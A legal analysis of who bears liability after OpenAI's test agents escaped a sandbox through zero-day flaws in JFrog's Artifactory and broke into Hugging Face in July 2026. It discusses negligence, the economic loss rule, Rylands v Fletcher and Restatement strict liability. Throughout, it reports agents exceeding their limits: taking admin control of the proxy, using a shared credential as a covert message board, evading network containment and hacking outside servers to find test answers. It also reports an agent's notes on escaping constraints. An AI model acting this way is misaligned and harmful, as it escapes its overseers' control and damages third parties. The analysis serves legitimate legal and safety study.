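# Who is liable when a vendor's software fails to contain an AI lab's model

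## The July 2026 escape and the three parties to the loss

AI companies test new models inside sealed-off computer environments built partly from other firms' software. If a flaw in that software lets a model out and the model damages an outsider's systems, three parties have to settle who bears the loss: the lab that developed the model and ran the test, the vendor that supplied the flawed software, and the victim, which had no part in the test or the software. Liability, the legal duty to pay for the loss, depends on contract terms, how careful each party was, and statutes that lawmakers mostly wrote with human hackers in mind.

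In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped through a flaw in Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that JFrog did not know about it when the models first exploited it.

### An isolated test with one way out

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its public products, to find out the most its models could do. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. Both ran as agents, choosing and carrying out long series of actions with no person directing each step.

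OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21, describing a "highly isolated environment" whose only network access was for installing software packages. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers normally download from public registries on the internet. A package proxy downloads them and keeps copies, so that machines without their own internet connection can still install them. The proxy itself has to reach the internet, which makes it a natural weak point in a sealed environment.

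Artifactory did this job, on machines that OpenAI ran. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI said it used such proxies to reduce direct contact with the outside and to make installation more reliable. Containment was therefore part of the proxy's purpose at OpenAI. But Artifactory is ordinarily used to store and distribute packages, and a package storage vendor has presumably promised less about containing a hostile model than a sandbox vendor would.

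### From the first signs to the patch

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

- May 26: Agents reached the internet through Artifactory for the first time. Around then an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, and also saw internet access that the rules forbade.
- June 26 and 27: Agents took administrator control of Artifactory through a previously unknown flaw. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.
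- July 4 to 7: Heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory out. Responders found the administrator-level compromise on July 5 and took the installation offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.
- July 8: Agents reached the internet again, this time through a separate unknown flaw in Artifactory.
- July 11 to 13: With credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.
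- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent whose origin it did not know.
- July 19 to 21: An alert inside OpenAI led its staff to the connection. They told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public a day later.
- July 27: JFrog released fixes for nine flaws in Artifactory.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. They had inferred that Hugging Face might store them.

Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company's known loss is therefore staff time, money and some confidential material. Purely financial loss is harder to recover in negligence than loss from injury or damaged property. There were also smaller victims. Agents took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company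 Modal and stored material in an account at another service, which OpenAI has not named.

OpenAI suffered a loss of its own. On July 19 agents broke into part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the company delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. OpenAI might want JFrog to pay for some of that loss. But the agents also used a published flaw in the Linux operating system during the break-in, and JFrog was not responsible for that flaw.

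### JFrog's account and the patch dates

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a blog post published on July 27 and extended on August 5, stresses that the customer hosted the software. JFrog detects problems and installs fixes for its cloud customers, but customers who run Artifactory on their own machines have to do more of that work. The post adds that "an upload credential left behind" gave the agents a shared memory. It also puts the computing effort behind the escape at 3 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that run AI models), which would help JFrog argue that no ordinary testing could have found these flaws.

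The point about the credential is stronger than JFrog's wording suggests. By OpenAI's account, it deliberately gave many workloads the same credential so they could fetch packages, and nobody had forgotten it. The agents used that credential to build their message board without exploiting any flaw.

JFrog's claim that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event" is harder to accept. The release notes in JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* show a fix on July 15 whose description matches the flaw OpenAI had reported on July 6. The nine further fixes followed on July 27. The public fix for another flaw, which agents began exploiting against OpenAI's own test systems on July 9, came on August 12. OpenAI's rebuild of July 5 and 6 does fit into two days, but that was when its own engineers withdrew the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable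 routes. JFrog may have sent OpenAI private fixes before the public ones, but on July 21 OpenAI wrote that it was still working with the vendor on a patch.

JFrog warns in the release notes that the flaws, chained together, become critical if the customer has switched on Anonymous Access, a setting that lets people use Artifactory without logging in. That warning could matter a good deal in court. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI mentions "anonymously readable portions of the Artifactory cache" in its report but doesn't explain how they became readable. If OpenAI had switched the setting on, JFrog could argue that the customer's own choice enabled the escape. OpenAI might answer with an advisory of August 12, in which JFrog admits that some versions could issue an anonymous user's token even with the setting off. The release of May 26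 no longer had that defect, so this answer depends on which version OpenAI was running, which OpenAI doesn't specify in its report.

The programmer Simon Willison counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the July 27 notes (*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026), while Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* gives nine. JFrog's full list has 43 advisories from about a month: 13 on July 27, 25 on August 12, four on August 25 and one on August 28. It does not show which of these flaws OpenAI's models found. The August 28 advisory carried the highest severity rating because an outsider with network access could become an administrator under the default configuration. Attackers were reportedly exploiting that flaw by September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

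The number 43 is weak evidence of carelessness, though a victim's lawyer would show it to a jury. People find more flaws in any large product once they look hard, and nothing in these advisories connects the August 28 flaw with the July escape.

### OpenAI's unknown flaw and its earlier warnings

Since July, OpenAI's main point has been that the models used "a previously unknown zero-day vulnerability" in another company's product. A company can hardly fix a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI's other defences also partly worked. On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got past them only through Artifactory.

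The August report narrows the defence. The flaw that agents used on July 8 was new to OpenAI, but the kind of failure was not. Agents had reached the internet through Artifactory in May and taken administrator control of it in June. OpenAI learned of the June compromise on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later on a rebuilt copy of the same product. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the monitoring system it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

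In mitigation, OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the message board meant. It had also blocked the routes it knew about, and after the rebuild, the first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses failed. The most important factual question in a claim against OpenAI is probably whether it did enough.

The design of the test also bears on fault. ExploitGym's makers have said that some of its tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be highly persistent, and it let some agents reason far more than its public products allow. A persistent agent with an unsolvable task and plenty of time has reason to look for another way, and OpenAI chose all of those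 conditions.

### Who noticed first, and for how long

In its July 21 post, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account. The two companies were describing different events. OpenAI's alert of July 19 concerned odd behaviour around Artifactory in its own network. The next day, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its own clean-up. OpenAI did not realise until then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

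Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, although OpenAI had seen trouble at its own end weeks before. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face earlier, but as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to July 16, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, while the technical report gives July 17.

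The length of the intrusion also varies between accounts. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from July 9 to July 13. Hugging Face, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". The shorter figure fits OpenAI's log, which records the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data early on July 11. The longer one includes preparation that agents did elsewhere. The difference matters for damages and for how much time OpenAI had to stop its own agents.

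### A victim that has chosen not to sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents did and to commit "$100 million worth of computing power" so that Hugging Face's users can build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* says, "Neither demand is a lawsuit," and TechSpot describes the requests as an alternative to legal action.

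That could change before the deadline for suing passes. In September, Fortune (2026) reported a $12.9 billion deal for the chip maker Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face, and a new owner may see the matter differently. Delangue's restraint also does not bind the other victims or public authorities. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

### Anthropic's incidents, where no vendor's flaw was needed

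Anthropic had a similar problem in the same year, with a different cause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

A misconfiguration is a mistake in setting up software that may itself work correctly. If it does, its maker has a good defense to any claim, and the next party to consider is whoever ran the environment. If the lab ran it, there is no obvious second party to pay for the loss. If an outside testing firm ran it, that firm is in roughly the same position as JFrog in the OpenAI case, except that it sold a service. A service provider is usually judged on whether it worked with reasonable care, and a bad setting is much easier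 to prove than carelessness in writing code that contained an unknown flaw.

### Contract, tort and statute

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. The parties write most of its rules themselves, including how much either can owe the other if something goes wrong, and it generally binds only them. A warranty is a promise about what a product is or does. The seller may state it, or the law may add it, as with the promise that goods are fit for their ordinary use. A seller that breaks a warranty is liable even if it was careful, so software contracts usually disclaim as many warranties as the law allows.

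Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. It lets a stranger sue. The commonest tort is negligence, and the person suing has to prove four things:

- The defendant owed a duty to take care.
- The defendant did less than a reasonable person or company would have done.
- That failure caused the harm.
- The harm is of a kind that the law compensates.

In a claim against OpenAI, the second point would mainly concern the decision to restart the tests on July 7. In a claim against JFrog, it would mainly concern whether a reasonable software maker would have found the flaws before the agents did.

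Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it did everything a reasonable company would do. American courts apply it in only a few situations, chiefly defective products and abnormally dangerous activities. If a court decided that testing hacking-capable models was abnormally dangerous, OpenAI's point about the unknown flaw would matter much less. A legislature can also create a right to sue by statute, as lawmakers have done for victims of unauthorized computer access.

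The three pairs of parties therefore meet on different legal ground.

| Parties | Contract between them | Main grounds for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and lab | None that covers the intrusion | Negligence, strict liability, computer-access statutes |
| Victim and vendor | None | Negligence, strict liability for defective products |
| Lab and vendor | Yes | Breach of contract or warranty, within the limits the contract sets |

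The first row needs a qualification, because OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and so had some kind of contract with it. But the agents got in with other users' credentials and through flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and a claim for the damage they did does not depend on the terms of OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, JFrog or both. If OpenAI had to pay, it could try to recover part of the money from JFrog, subject to any limits it had accepted when it acquired the software.

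## The victim's negligence claim against the lab

A company hacked by an escaped model would probably sue the lab for negligence. Legal experts expect most civil suits over such break-ins to be based on negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability mostly concerns goods that a company has sold or distributed, and OpenAI had not sold or distributed the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

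The victim has to show that the lab itself was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's wrong, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. So the claim has to rest on what people at the lab did before and during the test.

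### The lab's duty to outsiders

A negligence claim in California starts with section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Justice Cuéllar explained how judges apply it in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a unanimous decision of the state's Supreme Court. If carelessness hurts someone or physically damages property, judges presume that the defendant owed a duty of care. They then consider whether there is a good reason to make an exception, based on factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected with the defendant's conduct, how heavy a burden the duty would be and whether insurance is available.

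A lab would find it hard to get an exception, because it creates the risk for its own purposes and the outsider has no say in the test. But the presumption does not cover purely financial loss, which may be much of what a hacked company suffers. This is probably the victim's biggest difficulty, and it could end the case before a jury hears about the lab's precautions.

A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, bars anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The lab can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share the blame. *Excuses like 'AI did it' don't exist* (Lyons, 2026) quotes Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, who thinks existing American and European law already led to the same result.

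### Breach and the Hand formula

On breach, judges usually tell juries little more than to ask what a reasonable company would have done. The best-known attempt to make that standard more exact comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had handled the mooring lines carelessly, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's own attendant had gone ashore during working hours. Hand held the barge's owner partly to blame, reasoning that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

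B < P × L

An attendant on board would have protected the barge against other people's mistakes, much as a second barrier protects a lab against a flaw in a vendor's software. The tug crew's carelessness did not excuse the barge owner from taking its own precautions.

Suppose a lab runs a year of hacking tests behind a single vendor's product. All the figures that follow are invented.

- The chance that a model finds an unknown flaw in the product and gets out during the year is 5%.
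- An escape would cost outsiders $20 million.
- A second barrier, which shares no software or passwords with the first, would cost $300,000 for the year, including delays to the tests.
- When the first barrier fails, the second fails one time in ten.

Without the second barrier, the expected loss is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. With it, a model gets out only if both barriers fail. The chance of that is 0.5%, so the expected loss falls to $100,000. The lab could therefore prevent $900,000 of expected loss by spending $300,000, and under Hand's formula it would be negligent to leave the barrier out.

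The answer changes with the assumptions.

| Invented case | Chance of escape with one barrier | Chance with two | Expected loss prevented | More than $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier escapes, independent barriers | 5% | 0.5% | $900,000 | Yes |
| No earlier escapes, barriers with a shared weakness | 5% | 4% | $200,000 | No |
| One earlier escape, independent barriers | 30% | 3% | $5.4 million | Yes |

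In the middle row, the second barrier fails in 80% of the cases where the first one fails, perhaps because both accept the same credential. A second barrier like that isn't worth its price, so a victim's lawyer would have to show that a properly independent one was available.

The bottom row is closest to OpenAI's position on July 7, when it restarted its tests after the trouble of May and June. A company with that history can't reasonably assume the same probability of escape as one with a clean record. At 30%, even a pause in testing that cost $5 million would be justified if it prevented as much loss as the second barrier.

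A jury will not have figures this precise. Nobody publishes the odds that a model will find a flaw in a given product. L is the loss a careful company would have expected beforehand, which may be much larger than the loss that followed. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the reported theft "fairly benign" because the agents were after answers to a test, but adds that it is easy to imagine more sensitive targets. The mild outcome would lower the damages without showing that the risk was small.

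### A reputable product with an unknown flaw

OpenAI's best defence is that it chose a reputable product and could not have known about the flaw. Few people would expect an ordinary customer to search a vendor's code for new flaws. The novelty of the agents' behaviour also helps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that tort law struggles with AI agents partly because the developer may not have foreseen the specific path to the harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP, in an article published by eNCA, that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, although later defendants could not. Matthew Tokson, another law professor, said in the same article that the standard of care is "all a bit unwritten" because nothing like this had happened before.

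This defence works well against a claim that OpenAI should have found the flaw. A victim's lawyer would more likely argue that OpenAI should have planned for some flaw, because Artifactory was the test environment's only way out. California law is fairly helpful to that argument. Judges deciding whether a duty exists assess foreseeability by "the general sort of conduct at issue", as Cuéllar put it, so the victim need not show that OpenAI foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Jurors deciding whether OpenAI breached its duty look more closely at the facts, but the facts are also awkward for OpenAI.

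OpenAI was testing for the same skill that defeated Artifactory. In April 2026, three months before the break-in, Anthropic had announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws "in every major operating system and web browser" (quoted in Ramakrishnan). After that, a vendor's reputation was weak evidence that its product would contain such a model. OpenAI also had warnings from its own models' behavior in May and June. There may have been other warnings. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that one agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether those incidents were linked to the July escape.

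A public interest nonprofit sued OpenAI in California in late September, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Helen Toner (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that such an event was bound to happen. Her opinion carries some weight because she used to sit on OpenAI's board. But she published it a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and accidents tend to look more predictable afterwards, so the warnings from May and June are better evidence.

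The law firm Clyde & Co, in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), draws attention to the missing guardrails, which OpenAI had deliberately switched off. OpenAI can reasonably answer that leaving them on would have defeated the purpose of the test. But a lab that removes one protection has to rely more on the others, and measuring a model's full ability does not obviously require an internet connection.

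Romano Law, another firm, lists the need for external access among the facts that could decide a claim. If OpenAI could have copied in the software packages beforehand and cut the connection at modest cost, the quality of JFrog's product would matter much less. If the tests needed a live connection, OpenAI's choice of a well-known product to manage it looks more reasonable, at least until the first escape.

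Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Under negligence, a lab that had taken every sensible precaution would owe nothing, however large the damage. This is one reason Porcaro would hold labs liable without proof of fault. It is not clear that OpenAI took every sensible precaution, given its decision to restart the tests.

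### Why common practice does not settle the matter

OpenAI might argue that other companies tested their models in much the same way. Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside companies during security tests, though both labs attributed the break-ins to misconfigurations. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes negligence as harder to prove while AI safety norms are still emerging.

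The usual answer to an argument from common practice is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions for the Second Circuit. Two tugs lost coal barges in an Atlantic storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Their owner had followed common practice, since only one tug line supplied radios and the others left it to crews to bring their own. Hand still held the owner liable because a good radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

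Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a court can find that the whole industry was careless. That seems right for frontier AI, where a handful of companies could otherwise set their own legal standard. The decision also has a limit that would help OpenAI, because the radios Hand expected the tug owner to have were already on sale and known to work. A victim would have to identify a barrier that a lab could have installed by July 2026 and that would have held against these models. OpenAI's own network controls held against an agent on July 9, which is some evidence that such a barrier existed.

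### Inferring carelessness from the escape

A victim may not have to prove exactly what the lab did wrong. Under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), jurors may infer carelessness from the kind of accident that seldom happens without it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could find fault without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop a similar rule for AI models. Under this rule, if a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

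Jurors may reason this way whatever the formal rule is. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy warns companies that jurors may see unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

Res ipsa fits the July escape imperfectly. Its traditional form requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, but JFrog wrote the software that failed. A newer version suits the victim better because it requires only that such accidents ordinarily result from the negligence of companies like the defendant, though "ordinarily" is hard to define for an event with so few precedents. The victim might not need the doctrine in this case, because OpenAI has published so much about what its staff knew and when. Negligence would be harder to prove against a lab that disclosed less, and Ramakrishnan points out that many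 of the experts who could testify against a lab have worked for one or depend on one for access to its models.

### Linking the lab's mistake to the break-in

The victim also has to prove that the lab's carelessness caused the harm. In this case the victim, Hugging Face, at least knows whom to sue. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* observes that it took ten days to establish whose agents they were, even though an identifiable lab was behind them. If a small company or an anonymous user had been running them, Hugging Face might never have found out.

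Connecting the break-in to a particular mistake is harder. California courts ask whether the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, and it normally isn't one if the same harm would have happened anyway. Hugging Face might fail this test if it argued that OpenAI should have waited for JFrog's July 15 patch instead of restarting on July 7. The agents got out through a separate flaw, so waiting might only have delayed the escape by a week. Hugging Face would be safer arguing that OpenAI should have stopped using Artifactory as the route out, or put an independent barrier behind it, because either step would have guarded against flaws that nobody had found yet.

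A claim based on poor monitoring has a different weakness. OpenAI's new system might have raised an earlier alert, but the on-call staff might not have acted on it, since in June they saw no need to stop the run. California's rules of evidence also prevent a victim from using improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, so Hugging Face would need other evidence that this kind of monitoring was available and affordable before July.

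OpenAI might blame a superseding cause, which is a later event extraordinary enough to relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. JFrog's flaw is unlikely to qualify, because it was already in the software when the agents started work. The agents' decisions did come later, but Assembly Bill 316 stops OpenAI from using their autonomy as a defense, and OpenAI had set them to hack. Mistakes by JFrog or Hugging Face would more likely reduce OpenAI's share of the damages than defeat the claim.

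### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, a victim usually can't recover in negligence for financial loss unless it results from an injury or from physical damage to property. California's leading case is the Cuéllar decision, which arose from a gas leak that began in October 2015 at an underground storage facility near Los Angeles. Southern California Gas took four months to stop the leak, and about 15,000 people moved out of the area. Local businesses, including a day care centre and a martial arts school, lost customers and sued for lost income. They claimed no physical damage, and the court rejected their claim even assuming the gas company had been careless.

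The court's main worry was that it could find no sensible limit on who could recover. If a shop 4.9 miles from the leak could recover, it was hard to see why one 5.1 miles away could not, or the shop's suppliers, or their employees. There was no obvious end date either, since the businesses said that customers were still staying away. Drawing on earlier decisions about insurance, the court also reasoned that a business can estimate its possible losses and buy cover for them, while a company that causes an industrial accident can't predict how many strangers will claim. Cuéllar called the rule against recovery "the least-worst rule out there" but conceded that its result can be unfair.

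The main exception is for a "special relationship", which in California means that the victim was supposed to benefit from a transaction that the defendant then handled carelessly. In one case, a notary prepared a will carelessly, and the woman who should have inherited could sue him. In another, a builder working for a landlord finished late, and the restaurant renting the space recovered its losses. Hugging Face does not fit this pattern because OpenAI used Artifactory to supply its own tests with software, and nobody arranged that for Hugging Face's benefit.

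Hugging Face could argue that the reasons for the rule don't apply to it. The agents entered its own machines, whereas the gas leak hurt the local shops only by driving away their customers. Those shops are more like a company that lost a day's work because it couldn't download a model from Hugging Face. A court could also limit liability more easily than it could around a gas leak, because computer logs can record which systems an intruder entered and for how long.

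Cuéllar left room for this argument. In a footnote, he declined to say whether the problem of drawing lines persists "in cyberspace" and cited *Dittman v. UPMC*, a 2018 case in which Pennsylvania's highest court let employees sue their employer over purely financial losses from a data breach. But that employer had collected the stolen data from the employees, whereas OpenAI was not holding anything for Hugging Face.

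Ramakrishnan is much more pessimistic about the victim's chances. He imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy. He cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails through its system without damaging it. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps a "remedial black hole".

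He proposes that developers have a new duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. He defends this partly by pointing to labs' promises to governments to guard against such behaviour, and partly by comparing labs with employers. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim for a purely financial loss against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that he was a risk. OpenAI's warnings in May and June would make that comparison fairly close. But California's court preferred a firm rule to case-by-case exceptions in 2019, and it may leave a change of this size to the legislature.

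Much of the commentary since July has concerned foreseeability. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* says that no settled rule makes a lab liable for its agent's actions, and that the developer might be liable in negligence if a court saw the agent as a foreseeable risk. Kolochenko thinks the operator is likely to be liable for any damage. Ramakrishnan's objection is more serious than the doubts about foreseeability, because it would remain even if OpenAI admitted it had been careless.

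### Which of a hacked company's costs survive

The victim's claim depends largely on whether a court regards a hacked server as damaged property. If it does, the victim can also claim financial losses that follow from the damage. The table gives the likely results in California, though no court there has decided a case like this one.

| Cost | If hacked servers count as damaged property | If they do not |
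|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding machines | Recoverable | Probably barred |
| Forensic work and staff time | Recoverable where it concerns those machines | Probably barred |
| Lost business | Recoverable if the damage caused it | Barred |
| Copied data | Doubtful, because the original is intact | Probably barred |

The rebuilt machines are Hugging Face's best evidence of property damage. OpenAI would argue that the hardware still worked and that Cuéllar's definition requires "physical injury to property". Hugging Face would reply that a server its owner can't trust is useless until someone has wiped and reinstalled it. Courts have disagreed about similar questions, mostly in insurance disputes over corrupted data. Hugging Face at least has a stronger case than the company in Ramakrishnan's example, which suffered no tangible harm.

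The cost of the forensic investigation may well be larger. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. If the rebuilt servers count as damaged property, the cost of investigating them should be recoverable too. Checking machines that turned out to be untouched and replacing passwords across the company look more like precautions, so a court might refuse to compensate either.

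Hugging Face could easily claim lost business but would find it hard to prove, and its known losses do not include any. Negligence is a poor fit for the four private code repositories that agents downloaded, because the company still has them and has lost only their secrecy. Laws on computer access and trade secrets suit that harm better.

These limits weaken a lab's financial reason to take precautions. In the invented example, suppose that victims could recover only $4 million of their $20 million loss. The second barrier would then save the lab $180,000 in expected damages but cost it $300,000. A lab that cared only about its own money would leave the barrier out, even though the barrier would prevent $900,000 of expected loss to outsiders. The trial judge in the gas leak case warned that companies spared the full cost of their accidents "will underinvest in precautions". Cuéllar replied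 that regulation also deters carelessness and that the legislature can step in where gaps remain. It had already done so for oil spills, with a California statute that lets people recover lost profits without proving fault if they earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources.

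## Strict liability and duties the lab cannot hand to a vendor

If a lab took every reasonable precaution and its model escaped only because a vendor wrote the containment software carelessly, a negligence claim against the lab would fail. The lab might still be liable under two other doctrines. One is strict liability for dangerous things that escape. The other is the non-delegable duty, which a company can hire a contractor to perform while remaining liable for the contractor's carelessness.

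### The reservoir in Rylands v Fletcher

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks wanted a reservoir to supply their English mill with water, and left the work to an engineer and a contractor. During the digging, the builders came across five old mine shafts, loosely filled with soil and rubbish, and failed to seal them properly. Nobody realised that the shafts led through disused passages to a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. The weight of the water broke through the shafts and flooded the mine. The parties later agreed that the damage came to £937, according to legalguide.ie's *Dangerous Escapes*.

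After two lower courts disagreed about who should pay, the House of Lords held the mill owners liable in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Lord Cairns accepted that the engineer and the contractor had been careless and that the owners had known of no danger. He adopted Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below that anyone who "for his own purposes" brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril. Lord Cranworth said that the owner was responsible "however careful he may have been". Blackburn allowed an excuse if the victim was to blame, and perhaps for an act of God. Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, such as storing a large body of water.

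Like the mill owners, OpenAI kept something dangerous for its own purposes and relied on someone else's work to contain it. JFrog resembles the builders less closely, because it sold a standard product and may not have known that a lab was using it to contain a hacking model. That difference would not help OpenAI under Blackburn's rule, because the owner's liability did not depend on what the builders knew.

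### Later limits in England and Australia

Later judges narrowed the rule considerably. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone deliberately blocked a basin and left the tap running, flooding the premises below. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, held that the occupier was not responsible for a stranger's malicious act. It also held that an ordinary domestic water supply was a proper use of the building.

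In *Cambridge Water* (1993), the House of Lords added that the defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm. *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a post on the barristers' UK Human Rights Blog that compares Rylands with the July escape, explains that the defendant need not have foreseen how the harm would happen. That would help Hugging Face, because a break-in is a foreseeable result of letting out a model set to hack, even if nobody could have predicted the particular flaw in Artifactory.

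The House of Lords returned to the rule in *Transco v Stockport* (2003), after water from a council's leaking pipe washed away the ground under a gas main. The gas company lost. According to Litigation Letter's summary, the defendant must have done something extraordinary that created an exceptionally high danger if something escaped, "however unlikely an escape might have been thought to be". A hacking model could meet that test more easily than a water pipe. But the rule protects only property, and Lord Hoffmann thought it relevant that owners commonly insure their property, a point that *Insurance between neighbours* discusses. The rule is also part of the law of nuisance, which deals with neighbouring land, so it is hard to apply to a model that travels over a network.

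Very few claims based only on Rylands have succeeded in the past century, according to Estates Gazette. UK Human Rights Blog says there is a case for a new form of strict liability, because victims may be unable to find out what went wrong inside an AI system. But it says English judges are unlikely to create one, since most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim.

In 1994, the High Court of Australia made the Rylands rule part of negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones*. A contractor's welding had set fire to packs of insulation, and the fire ruined a company's frozen vegetables. But the court also held that someone who brings a dangerous substance onto premises has a non-delegable duty of care, so the port authority had to pay for its contractor's carelessness. Fletcher would presumably have won under that approach too, because his neighbours' builders were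 careless.

### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, as blasting is, American courts usually turn to the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Four sections of the Restatement Second matter here:

- Section 519 makes the person carrying on the activity liable for harm to people, land or movable property, even if that person used the utmost care. It covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous.
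- Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify.
- Section 521 exempts people acting under certain public duties, which would not help a lab running its own test.
- Section 522 keeps the defendant liable even if a third person's unexpected conduct causes the harm, whether that conduct was innocent, negligent or reckless.

Under section 522, OpenAI could not escape strict liability by proving that JFrog was careless. The section does not mention deliberate harm, so a lab would have a better defence if, for example, a spy had planted the flaw in the vendor's product.

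But the victim would first have to persuade a court that testing a model for hacking ability is abnormally dangerous under section 520.

- Degree of risk: Models from several labs broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so the risk of a break-in is plainly high. Whether a break-in harms property is less clear, as in negligence.
- Size of the likely harm: The agents chose their own target, and a hospital or a power company could suffer far more than Hugging Face did.
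- Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk: OpenAI's claim that nobody could have known about the flaw suggests that it cannot. The possibility of running the test with no internet connection suggests that it can.
- How common the activity is: Companies test software for security flaws every day, but few of them do it with an unfiltered frontier model.
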